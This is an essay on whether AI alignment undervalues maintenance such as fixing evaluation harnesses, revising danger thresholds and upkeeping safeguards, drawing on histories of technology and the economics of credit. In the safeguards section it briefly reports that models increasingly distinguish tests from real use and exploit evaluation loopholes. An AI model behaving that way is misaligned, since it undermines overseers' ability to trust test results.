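# Status of conceptual research and maintenance work in AI alignment

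## What kinds of alignment work are being ranked

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even as the systems grow more capable. The modern field grew from the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. Most academics thought it very fringe until recently, as the journalist Celia Ford recounts in her December 2025 Transformer article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. AI companies and non-profit organisations now do much of the work, and universities struggle to match their resources.

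Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI systems, including company procedures and government standards. It reserves "alignment" for the technical problem of making sure that a highly capable system's objectives and behaviour stay compatible with human values even in the worst conditions. People who argue about prestige seldom distinguish the two, and many of the jobs at issue serve both.

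Critics inside and outside the alignment field say that new ideas bring more prestige, easier entry and clearer credit than the work of keeping tests, safeguards and policies functioning. An unnamed commenter in an online thread, *Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field*, complained that people pursue research that looks good to their peers and neglect the "boring grunt work" of lobbying in Washington. This is one person's interpretation of a slogan, and "grunt work" could cover many kinds of work, so it helps to list the jobs that a single worry creates.

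### One worry and the work it creates

Before anyone can test whether an AI model would help someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon, someone has to decide how much help would count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds that three leading AI companies have published. OpenAI's is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's is whether the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's refers to low- and medium-resourced actors, and to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

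The three sound alike and are hard to apply. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's threshold. It also has a higher threshold, for weapons far worse than past catastrophes. It conceded that, on a very literal reading of this higher threshold, many existing models already give significant help. The company said that this reading did not capture the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording.

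Working out how such a threshold should be defined is a small example of conceptual research, which uses argument, definition and mathematics to work on alignment, such as by stating what the problem is or what would solve it. Most conceptual research is further from any product. In a guide from about 2023, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours described theorists as people who reason about the hypothetical behaviour of future systems and often prove theorems or build mathematical frameworks.

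An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, a researcher might give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Running such a test is empirical research, meaning experiments on existing AI models that aim to produce a new finding or method.

Someone also has to keep the test running. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the benchmark, which fixes the tasks and the scoring, from the harness, the software that sends the tasks to a model, collects the answers and reports a result. A sound benchmark on a fragile harness gives unreliable numbers. Zhao and colleagues gathered 19,638 reports that users and developers had filed about 57 harnesses for machine learning of all kinds, and used language models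 to help sort 16,560 of them by cause. About 41% concerned the stage at which a harness loads its models, data and scoring tools. For example, a test that worked last month can stop working because a company changes the address at which outside software reaches its model, or because a dataset moves or changes format. Errors in the scoring itself made up only 8.3% of the reports.

A broken test can keep running. Because results are usually averages, a fault can change the score slightly, and a reader may attribute the difference to the model. Only 8.8% of the harnesses had a feature to warn of a drop in scores between runs.

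Evaluation engineering means building, checking, running and repairing the software, tasks and isolated environments that evaluations need. Zhao and colleagues use the term only for the software work.

Test results inform safeguards, which are measures around a deployed model that limit misuse or harmful behaviour, such as filters, monitors or access rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI, for example, had no definitive evidence that its GPT-5 model met the threshold, but treated it as if it did. Safeguards adopted this way still need a good deal of work afterwards, because users find ways round them and new models behave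 differently under them. The tests also become less reliable over time. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Work of this sort is maintenance, which keeps an existing tool, test, safeguard or rule functioning as conditions change. Its product is continued function.

The last kind of work is policy implementation, which turns a policy idea or law into working practice through drafting, standards, staffing, inspection and enforcement. For example, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define these as risks of contributing materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Someone still has to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, which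 is hard for outsiders because companies often rely on their own private tests.

### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

Critics who say that the field looks down on practical work may mean that it ranks theory above engineering (roughly, arguing about AI systems above building things), or that it ranks novelty above maintenance. These are different complaints, because engineering can be either new work or maintenance. Designing an evaluation that nobody has run before is new engineering work, and it can carry a title, a list of authors and a claim to be first. Repairing the same evaluation two years later is also engineering, but it comes with none of these.

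Theory also needs maintenance. When Anthropic rewords a threshold because the old wording no longer identifies the danger, it is doing repair work that is entirely conceptual.

| | Something new | Upkeep of something that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Proposing what a danger threshold should measure | Rewording a published threshold that no longer fits its purpose |
| Engineering | Designing the first test of whether a model helps novices | Repairing that test after a model's access address changes |
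| Policy | Proposing a law on catastrophic risk | Inspecting companies under the law and revising its standards |

These kinds of work overlap. In Zhao and colleagues' count, the most common cause of reports, at 24.3%, was a missing feature in the harness, so these reports were requests to build something. An evaluation engineer may add a feature and fix a broken download on the same day. Policy implementation is also mixed, since the first inspection office under a new law is itself a new institution.

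The field's prejudice is probably not simply against engineering, since *From Papers to Progress* (2026) describes a similar one in software engineering research. It reports that journals, conferences, hiring committees and funders there reward new techniques, and that researchers who spend their time on replication or shared infrastructure risk getting neither a leading publication nor credit towards promotion. One participant complained that too much effort goes into chasing the new. A field could therefore value its engineers highly and still undervalue maintenance. It could also neglect theory while rewarding new experiments, so we can't infer much about the status of maintainers from evidence about theorists.

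### Status, pay, funding and demand

Status is the esteem people get from their peers for doing a kind of work. Credit is narrower. It is the recognition, such as authorship, a prize or a promotion, that a named person receives for a contribution. Neither is the same as money or jobs, although people often switch between them when arguing about prestige.

Salaries in alignment mostly reflect what engineers could earn at technology companies, so they are weak evidence of whom alignment researchers admire. 80,000 Hours reported that safety organisations, including small non-profits, pay competitively to attract people, and it gave the 2020 median for a San Francisco software engineer, $222,000, as a benchmark.

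Ford reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in her account (and the main funder of Transformer), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Grant records show funding but not necessarily prestige, since funders may back a kind of work because they think it is important and short of people.

The number of vacancies and how long they stay open show hiring demand. 80,000 Hours found fewer jobs in theoretical than in empirical safety work, especially for "contributors", who carry out research that someone else leads. But a field with few jobs can still be highly esteemed, as pure mathematics is. Many open vacancies could mean either that employers value the work or that applicants avoid it.

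Measuring status directly requires knowing what peers think of each other's work or how they treat each other because of it. Alignment researchers could rank kinds of work in a survey by how much respect each brings. Records of prizes, promotions and invitations to speak would also help if someone sorted them by type of contribution. Job choices are weaker evidence, because a person who gives up salary for a research post may want the esteem or may just find the research more interesting.

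### How people gain standing

Alignment researchers have built their own ways of deciding who is worth listening to. Academic publishing was too slow for many of them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers therefore post papers to preprint servers before peer review, and some publish first on LessWrong, a web forum where people in the field gather. Adam Gleave, founder of the research group FAR.AI, told her that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

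The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members. Its moderators advise newcomers to write a lot of excellent alignment material and post it on LessWrong. Having a job in alignment is not enough, so someone could keep a company's safety tests working for years and still not qualify, although the rule would also exclude an experimenter who never posts.

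Newcomers also gain status through fellowships and grants. Fellowships are selective, fixed-term training programmes that pair them with established mentors; the best known is MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. Many of the grants come from a small circle of donors. Personal connections matter in all of this. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Ford it is much easier to take someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet".

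Ford worries that such a small circle mistakes agreement for truth and crowds into a few topics. She quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, the esteem of a few people can draw many researchers to a topic. But he is describing a shift between research topics, and Ford's article does not compare research with maintenance.

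In an earlier study of the same institutions from outside, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues asked how the AI safety community sustains itself. They described it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and examined four places where it forms: web forums together with career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that community-building and knowledge production reinforce each other. For example, a student finds a forum, takes career advice shaped by its ideas, joins a company and keeps reading the forum's research.

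The study is best read as history, because the funding that prompted it has since collapsed. In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said the study's starting point was the money that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting into the field in 2022 through his fund. The study's vetting is also a reason for caution. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue in which it appeared, said in the same interview that the contributors, who were all writing about power in AI, had peer-reviewed one another's papers.

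The four places Ahmed and colleagues chose all produce ideas or recruits, and none is a place where people do maintenance work. That fits the critics' claim that maintainers are invisible in this culture, but it may equally reflect where the researchers chose to look.

### Three questions, and the evidence for them

The complaint about prestige contains three claims, and each could be true without the next.

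Do people in the field respect new ideas more than maintenance, regardless of how much they pay for either?

The status of a kind of work may not change whether people do it. Someone may know that repairing tests brings little admiration and take the job anyway, for the salary or because it needs doing.

Even if status draws some people away from important work, the work may still get done, because enough people may remain or employers may raise pay until the posts fill. Important work can also go undone for reasons unrelated to status, such as a lack of money, company secrecy or a shortage of skilled people.

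Hardly anyone has measured status in alignment directly. The nearest statistics describe what researchers publish. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 0.8% drew on deployed systems, 0.4% audited a deployed system, and 93.8% relied on automated metrics. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the central claim, and found none. He coded the papers alone, presents the result as a pilot, and calculates that the true share of papers mentioning such a check could be as high as 28%. Both counts are consistent with a field that rewards novelty. But because maintenance work often goes unpublished, they would look much the same if many people were auditing and repairing systems inside companies.

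Most of the remaining evidence is testimony in interviews, forum posts and essays, often from people with a stake in the answer. I would give it some weight on whether a ranking exists, since esteem depends partly on what people in the field perceive. It is weaker evidence on whether the ranking changes careers, because most of the people it discouraged have left no account. To establish that important work goes undone, someone has to name the work and show that nobody did it.

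## What historians of technology found about maintainers

Some historians of technology make a similar complaint about engineering as a whole and have tried to quantify it. The best known are Andrew Russell and Lee Vinsel, who held a conference on maintenance at the Stevens Institute of Technology in April 2016. The conference started as a joke about Walter Isaacson's *The Innovators*, a history of the hackers and geniuses behind the digital revolution. According to Scientific American's *What's So Great about Innovation?*, the organisers imagined a rival volume called *The Maintainers*, about the bureaucrats, standards engineers and introverts who made technologies that "kind of work most of the time".

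That month, Russell and Vinsel argued in *Hail the Maintainers* (2016), an essay for the online magazine Aeon, that innovation is only a small piece of what happens with technology. Another excerpt, in the reading list for WBUR's 2019 radio programme *Is There Such A Thing As Too Much Innovation?*, contains their bolder claim that maintenance, repair and other mundane labour affect daily life more than the vast majority of innovations do.

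### Innovation and talk about innovation

In *Make Maintainers*, a later chapter on engineering education, Russell and Vinsel distinguish innovation from "innovation-speak". They accept that innovation, the making of new things, has played an essential part in economic growth. Innovation-speak is public talk that treats newness as good in itself. In *A critique of innovation*, Russell complains that whole societies speak of innovation as they speak of love or courage, and rarely ask who benefits from it. Russell and Vinsel's book *The Innovation Delusion* (2020) is harsher. Pang (2020), a Silicon Valley futurist, quotes their description of innovation-speak as "a sales pitch about a future that doesn't yet exist" in a sympathetic review, *A Modest Proposal for Building the Future*.

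One of their examples is University Innovation Fellows, a programme that trains students to act as "change agents" in their own universities. Russell and Vinsel found a great deal on its website about change and creativity but very little about which changes would be desirable.

Russell and Vinsel think talk about innovation devalues most technical work by misleading the people who will do it. Universities tell engineering students that they will invent things. Most graduates then take jobs keeping existing systems going, and some feel that their teachers and parents lied to them. The claim that graduates feel lied to is the weakest part of the argument, since Russell and Vinsel support it with anecdotes from leaders in business and education.

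Russell and Vinsel's history of how invention gained its prestige begins with work by Deirdre McCloskey and Joel Mokyr on the British Industrial Revolution. On this account, as invention gained social standing, more capable people went into it, and the change in values helped to bring the revolution about. By the late nineteenth century Americans had a "cult of invention" around men such as Thomas Edison. In the late 1950s and 1960s economists including Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow proposed that technological change was a significant cause of economic growth, and by the late 1970s advocates of "innovation policy" wanted governments to promote it. If the account of the Industrial Revolution is right, status does steer careers, and in this case admiring novelty did an enormous amount of good, though Russell and Vinsel don't draw that conclusion themselves.

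### What the figures count

Three figures in *Make Maintainers* support the claim that most technical work is maintenance, and each counts something different.

Russell and Vinsel write that over 70 percent of engineers maintain or oversee existing systems instead of designing new ones. They attribute this to "one study", but their note cites two whole books, *The Shock of the Old* by the historian David Edgerton and a collection of essays by Svante Lindqvist, and gives no country or year. The figure counts people by type of job, and "overseeing" would cover someone who manages a working power station as well as someone who repairs one.

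*Fixing things that can never be broken* (Ensmenger 2008), a paper on the history of software, says that engineers and inventors dislike maintenance and generally don't do it. This is consistent with the 70 percent figure if most of that group oversee systems while technicians do the repairs, or if the writers mean different people by "engineers".

Russell and Vinsel say that about 70 percent of software budgets goes to maintenance and upkeep and only about 8 percent to new design, figures they credit to a paper that Nathan Ensmenger gave at the 2016 conference. Some of the remaining 22 percent or so probably pays for writing and testing new programs, in which case 8 percent understates the share spent on new work.

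In his 2008 paper, Ensmenger put maintenance at 50 to 70 percent of all software spending since the early 1960s. Software doesn't wear out, but even a payroll program that works perfectly needs changing when the tax law changes. He explains that by the early 1980s the industry recognised three kinds of maintenance: corrective (fixing bugs), perfective (improving performance) and adaptive (fitting the program to a changed environment). One study from that period attributed at most a fifth of maintenance work to emergency fixes. Most of the rest was "enhancements", and one common definition also included adding new functions, training staff and answering users' questions.

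So the high figure depends on a wide definition of maintenance. Adapting a program so it keeps doing its job is maintenance in the ordinary sense, but adding a function it never had is closer to new development.

The Shape of Code, a blog on software engineering, disputes even the wide figure. Its post *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) uses data on IBM mainframe applications to estimate that companies spend an average of 81 cents on maintaining an application for each dollar they spent developing it, which would make maintenance about 45 percent of the lifetime cost. The post attributes the higher figure to survivorship bias. Most applications have short lives and cost little to maintain, while a few last a long time and cost a great deal, so anyone who looks only at programs in current use will overestimate the cost of maintaining a typical one. At any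 given moment, 79 percent of the applications still under maintenance have a ratio of maintenance to development cost above one, and 51 percent have a ratio above five.

This estimate covers one kind of software and, as its author concedes, assumes the same maintenance cost every year. It is also an average across applications, whereas Ensmenger's range is a share of all spending, which a few large, old systems can strongly affect. Maintenance is clearly a large part of software's cost, but 70 percent is the top of a disputed range.

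The last of the three figures compares maintenance with research across a whole economy. Russell and Vinsel, citing Edgerton, report that maintenance costs in a long-running Canadian survey came to between 11 and 21 percent of GDP, compared with about 2 percent for research and development in rich countries today. *Maintenance and Repair* (McGrattan and Schmitz 1999) also uses a Canadian survey, and puts the upkeep of equipment and structures at about 6 percent of GDP from 1961 to 1993. Russell and Vinsel don't explain what their higher range includes, so the lower figure is safer, and it is still about three times the share that goes to research and development.

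Research and development is a narrow measure of spending on new things, though, because it leaves out spending on new factories and machines. Maintenance looks less dominant when compared with that kind of investment. McGrattan and Schmitz say only that maintenance is large relative to investment and that the two are to some extent substitutes.

According to Pang's summary of *The Innovation Delusion*, two-thirds of American workers maintain infrastructures, places or people, and 65 percent of maintenance workers earn less than $20 an hour. A category that includes looking after people is very wide. *Make Maintainers* even counts going to a birthday party as maintenance, since it keeps up a relationship. With a definition this wide, it is not surprising that most work counts as maintenance.

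### Prizes and training

Russell and Vinsel's best evidence on prestige comes from prizes. The IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, awards its highest prize, the Medal of Honor, based on an achievement's significance, originality, impact on society and the profession, and resulting publications and patents. An engineer who kept a city's power on for thirty years might do well on impact but would struggle on originality and probably have no patents. The National Academy of Engineering typically gives its highest award, the Draper Prize, for new inventions. The academy's 2008 list of Grand Challenges for Engineering consists almost entirely of calls to create new things.

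This is fairly direct evidence of a ranking, because engineering societies choose whom to honour. A count of past winners by type of work would strengthen it, but Russell and Vinsel don't provide one. Very few people win such prizes, and colleagues in an ordinary office may respect each other for quite different things from those the prizes reward.

Engineering education also favours new work. American engineering degrees commonly end with a "capstone" project in which students build something such as a robot, an electric car or a drone, although most engineers do no design once they have a job. Nine of the thirteen case studies in Gail Baura's textbook *Engineering Ethics* (2006) deal wholly or mostly with research, design and development. Russell and Vinsel suggest that students could use their capstone projects to update old code or help a local transport agency improve its maintenance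 routines instead. Melinda Hodkiewicz already teaches engineering students at the University of Western Australia the standard methods for planning maintenance. One of her students wrote from an internship at a petroleum company that nearly everything from the class had been useful there.

A mismatch between courses and jobs can be justified. Universities may reasonably teach design because it is hard to pick up at work, while a new employee can learn a particular plant's upkeep only at that plant. The Australian student's experience suggests that some knowledge of upkeep does transfer, but this evidence comes from a single letter.

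Ensmenger offers reasons why programmers avoid maintenance. It seldom involves design, so they consider it boring and low-status. They also have to work on live systems, where mistakes have immediate consequences, and untangle code that someone else wrote and barely documented. Only the first of these reasons concerns status, and the others would put programmers off even if maintenance were prestigious.

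### Old tools, housework and repair

Other scholars are often cited alongside Russell and Vinsel but make different claims. Edgerton's point is about what historians and statisticians notice. In *The Shock of the Old* (2007), he looks at the technologies people use rather than those they have just invented, and finds that most are old and ordinary. He also points out that economic statistics often leave out maintenance, which makes it hard to discuss as a social process.

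Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983) is about housework, much of which is maintenance. Her best-known finding is that household appliances took over heavy chores but gave housewives little extra free time, because standards of cleanliness rose and servants and other family members did less. New technology can therefore create maintenance work as well as reduce it. Housework is also essential work that brings neither public recognition nor a wage.

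In "Rethinking Repair" (2014), Steven Jackson proposes that scholars start from breakdown and decay, and argues that people who fix things "know and see different things" from designers and users. This is a reason to listen to maintainers regardless of how many there are. Someone who repairs a system every week learns how it fails, which its designer may never find out.

Steven Shapin's article "The Invisible Technician" (1989) is about who gets credit for experiments. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, employed assistants who built and ran much of his apparatus and recorded what happened. His publications rarely mention them, and usually not by name. Shapin argues that readers trusted a gentleman's word, while the assistants were paid servants who were not regarded as authors of knowledge, however skilled they were. These assistants were often doing new experiments, so their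 case shows that hands-on work can go unrecognised even when it leads to a discovery.

Shannon Mattern brings much of this work together in *Maintenance and Care*, published in Places Journal, and warns against romanticising maintenance. She cites Fobazi Ettarh's argument that librarians accept low pay and growing workloads because everyone, including librarians themselves, treats the job as a calling. Raising the esteem of maintainers could have the same effect if employers offered respect in place of money. Mattern also advises asking exactly what people are maintaining. Egyptian farmers in the Nile Valley clear irrigation ditches partly to maintain ties with their neighbours, so counting cleared ditches would miss part of the work's purpose.

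### Objections and replies

Economists have a standard reason for giving innovators special rewards. An inventor usually can't charge everyone who benefits, since rivals copy the idea and many users gain more than they pay. Private firms therefore invent less than would be good for society, and prizes, patents and prestige encourage more invention. But the owner of a lift gets most of the benefit of having it serviced. On this view, innovators should receive more esteem than maintainers even if their work is equally necessary.

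Russell and Vinsel concede that innovation has benefits and say they are criticizing how people talk about it, which leaves this argument mostly unanswered. A better reply is that some upkeep also benefits people who never pay for it. Technical standards are an example. According to a *New York Times* essay excerpted by WBUR, a laptop in a 2010 study used 251 standards, and companies such as IBM and Microsoft had created only a fifth of them. Committees and other bodies created the rest, which benefit everyone who makes or buys a computer. Where the benefits of upkeep are shared in this way, the economists' case for special rewards applies to it too.

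Another objection is that markets already pay for the right amount of maintenance. *Innovative Maintenance, Maintaining Innovation*, a libertarian essay from 2017, argues that people can judge from prices when to maintain and when to innovate, and that planned economies have a poor record of upkeep. It blames politics for the state of American infrastructure and finds little or no evidence that voters neglect repairs because innovation distracts them. Its main example is the New York subway, whose trouble it attributes to too little innovation, since the city has been slow to adopt newer signals that would let trains run closer together. According to the essay, the subway's lowest-ranking maintenance workers earn more than the average private-sector employee in New York.

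In a 2017 *New York Times* essay, Russell and Vinsel say that the subway relies on emergency repairs because it gets too little preventive upkeep. They agree that officials fail to provide the money but call this a symptom of a culture that glorifies innovation and treats upkeep as drudgery.

The economist Larry Summers, whom Mattern quotes, has a simpler explanation. Nobody names a maintenance project after a politician, and few politicians are blamed for delaying one. His argument is about credit for the people who control the budget. If Summers is right, honouring track workers would do little for the subway unless it also changed what a governor gains by paying for repairs. Mattern adds that the mayor and the governor spent years disputing which of them was responsible, and such a dispute can leave work undone however much people admire it.

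Maintenance can also preserve what people ought to replace. In *Point/Counterpoint*, an IEEE debate with Russell and Vinsel, the aerospace engineer Ella Atkins says it may be better to replace decades-old technology than to repair it. Sometimes a new design removes most of the need for maintenance. In a 2026 Hoover Institution interview, the writer Stewart Brand, whose recent book praises maintenance, says that electric motorcycles have almost no moving parts and need hardly any upkeep. The Shape of Code argues that companies are probably right not to spend extra on making software maintainable, because most of it won't last long enough to repay the cost.

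In *Make Maintainers*, Russell and Vinsel say that people should adopt better methods when they find them, provided that others don't suffer for it, and that engineers should design things to be easy to maintain. *Decoding Innovation*, Brock's (2020) account of a public event about their book, reports that they discussed when to stop maintaining a system and retire it, and that the moderator pressed them on how much innovation would be lost to extra maintenance. Russell and Vinsel also describe adopting a new technology as taking on "technological debt", since someone will have to look after it. That is a good reason to consider future upkeep before adopting anything new, but it doesn't settle how much upkeep is enough.

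### What carries over to another field

Historians of technology have shown that a technical field can depend heavily on work that its prizes and courses overlook. Their research suggests checking for the same pattern in AI alignment by looking at the criteria for awards and promotion, the projects trainees do, whether anyone counts the hours spent on upkeep, and whose names appear on results.

The findings about software should carry over best, since the harnesses that run AI evaluations are software. The harness faults that Zhao and colleagues collected fit Ensmenger's point that programs must constantly be adapted to their surroundings. For example, a test can fail because a company has changed how outside users access its model.

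These percentages don't carry over to alignment, where the right share for maintenance could be well above or well below the share in older industries. Much of the code in alignment is only a few years old, and if it resembles the IBM applications, its users will abandon most of it before upkeep costs more than development did. But AI models change every few months, so a test may need adapting far more often than a payroll program does.

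Maintenance can take up a large share of labour and carry little prestige even when enough of it is being done. A hospital may be clean even though cleaning it takes many hours and wins few awards. To show that there is too little maintenance, someone has to compare what another hour of it would achieve with what the same hour would achieve on something new.

There is direct evidence that maintenance of American infrastructure has been left undone. Mattern cites the American Society of Civil Engineers, which in 2017 reported a $90 billion backlog of transit maintenance, one in five miles of road in poor condition, and six billion gallons of treated water lost each day. The society's members stand to gain from more spending, but leaking pipes are easy to verify. In alignment, a similar list of broken tests and outdated safeguards would be much better evidence of neglect than any comparison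 of prestige. Testing whether low status caused the neglect would require further evidence, such as a comparison between upkeep that brings credit and similar upkeep that doesn't, at the same pay.

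## Why maintenance earns less credit than discovery

Maintenance can earn little credit even among people who have nothing against it. Scientists reserve credit for whoever gets a result first. Nobody sees the failures that careful engineers prevent. A team that skips maintenance usually gets more done for a while, so it looks better. These explanations predict different things about a research field, so evidence could favour one over another.

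### Credit for being first

In 1957, the sociologist Robert Merton described the priority rule, under which scientists credit a discovery to the first person or team to make it. Whoever comes second gets little or no credit, however close behind they were.

The philosopher Michael Strevens defends the priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way of spreading researchers across competing programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. He argues that the rule does this especially well where a second success adds little to the first, as when two groups work out the structure of the same molecule.

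In a hypothetical case, two programmes pursue the same discovery, one with an 80 percent chance of success and the other with a 50 percent chance. If both succeed, each is equally likely to get there first. The weaker programme raises the overall chance of a discovery only from 80 to 90 percent, because most of its successes would duplicate the stronger programme's. If scientists gave full credit for every success, the weaker programme would receive 0.5 of a discovery's credit on average. Under the priority rule, which credits only the first to succeed, it would receive 0.3. That is still more than the 0.1 it contributes, but the gap is smaller, so fewer researchers have a reason to join the weaker programme.

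The priority rule also encourages openness. Competitors can use a finding as soon as its discoverer publishes it, but Scientific American describes priority as a strong incentive to publish anyway.

The priority rule credits whoever does something first, so repairing an old test earns no more credit than duplicating a discovery. But the repair isn't a duplicate, since without it nobody would have a working test. Strevens's defence of the rule applies where later successes add little, so it doesn't justify withholding credit from later work that adds a lot.

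Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the defence also assumes the first result will hold up when someone repeats the study. He doubts that it generally will, and argues that the priority rule systematically discourages people from checking. Checking a result is different from keeping a test usable, but both earn less credit because they come after the discovery.

Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that Strevens's account of the priority rule overlooks how news of discoveries spreads through a scientific community. They therefore doubt that the rule simply rewards people for the benefits they produce. The way news spreads also puts maintainers at a disadvantage, because researchers tell each other about new tests but rarely announce that an old one still works.

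Scientific communities can change how much they reward publishing first. eLife and the PLoS journals introduced "scoop protection", which lets researchers publish findings identical to ones already in print. According to *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, the journals wanted to reduce the outsized rewards for being first, and some worried that racing leads to sloppy work. The policy helps researchers who narrowly lose a race, but not those who keep old results usable.

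If maintenance earns less credit because of the priority rule, researchers would probably prefer launching a new benchmark to repairing an old one that would do the same job. Those who did repair old benchmarks would probably try to publish the repair as a new version with its own name and authors. The effect would probably be weaker among company engineers whose pay and promotion don't depend on publishing. This explanation would be less plausible if those engineers neglected upkeep as much as university researchers did, or if hiring committees already gave as much credit for maintaining a widely used tool as for writing it.

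### Failures that don't happen

Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure each year, and good maintenance halves this to 5 percent. In most years nothing goes wrong either way. About 59 percent of neglected systems would get through five years without a failure, while about 23 percent of well-maintained ones would have at least one. If a manager compared one careful team with one careless team over five years, there would be a 13 percent chance that only the careful team had a failure.

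Telling the two failure rates apart takes roughly 430 system-years of records in each group, or 43 years of records from ten maintained systems and ten neglected ones. This assumes the usual statistical standards of a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Across 430 systems, maintenance would prevent about 20 failures a year. That could be enormously valuable, but nobody can identify which 20 systems would have failed, or who should get credit for preventing those failures.

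This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that people judge maintenance only by whether something fails. Colleagues can often judge it better by inspecting the work. An engineer can see a worn seal on a pump, or try known attacks on a filter and count how many get through.

The effect of upkeep is also much easier to measure when failures are frequent. If upkeep cuts the chance of a breakdown from 50 to 25 percent each month, about 58 system-months with upkeep and 58 without are enough to detect the difference. Five systems in each group provide that in a year. So the value of repairing test software that often breaks should be easier to see than that of guarding against a rare disaster.

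Voters face a similar problem when they judge how a government prepares for floods and hurricanes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares county-level votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money each county received in the three years before each election. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. The analysis controls for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county, lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections, so the results rest on how spending and votes changed within each county.

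Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote took about $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although they estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage, about $7 of it within a single election cycle. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

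The $15 figure is rough, with a range of about $3 to $27 based on the standard error of the underlying estimate. It is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list might do less good. But a dollar spent on preparedness would be worthwhile even if it avoided only $3 of damage.

The study is less clear about why voters behave this way. If preparedness fails to win votes because people don't notice it, large projects should have done better than small ones, but they didn't. Voters also didn't reward projects that a president started and finished within one term, so confusion about which president to credit probably isn't the main reason. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so they couldn't test whether news reports made the difference.

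They found that relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Grants to local governments for work such as clearing debris won none, though residents could presumably see that the debris had gone. Voters may simply reward whoever sends them a cheque. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward that as well. This is therefore good evidence that people fail to reward prevention, but fairly weak evidence that they fail because they can't see it. The same may apply to research, where someone who repairs a shared test helps every user a little, much as a levee helps every resident, and no one user has much reason to reward them.

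A disaster can make people care about prevention for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64 percent of the vote. Late that year, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The surveys worded the question differently, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

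If maintenance earns less credit because its benefits are hard to see, then credit for prevention in a research field should rise after a public failure and then fade. People who look after things that often break should get more credit than people who guard against rare disasters, and maintainers should get more credit from close colleagues than from distant funders. Invisibility would be a poor explanation if close colleagues understood how much risk the work removed and still thought little of it.

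### Neglect that pays at first

People can neglect upkeep even when they know it matters, because the benefits of skipping it come before the harm. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how this happens in companies. Its title came from an engineer at a car company.

In Repenning and Sterman's model, a team's output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of their process, which includes things like the reliability of their machines. Capability wears away unless someone spends time maintaining or improving it. When output falls short of a target, managers press for more. People work longer hours, and when they have no more hours to give, they skip maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises immediately, because the machines are still in good order. Later the machines break down more often, output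 falls short again, and people have even less time for upkeep. Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap".

A toy model, much simpler than theirs and with invented numbers, shows the timing. Let K be the condition of a team's tools, starting at 1, and let m be the share of time the team spends on upkeep. Output each month is K(1 − m). The next month's K is 0.95K + 0.5m, so the tools lose 5 percent of their condition each month and upkeep adds some back. In the table, the careful team spends a tenth of its time on upkeep (m = 0.1), just enough to keep K at 1, and the careless team spends none (m = 0).

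| Month | Careful team's output | Careless team's output | Careful team's total | Careless team's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3.60 | 3.71 |
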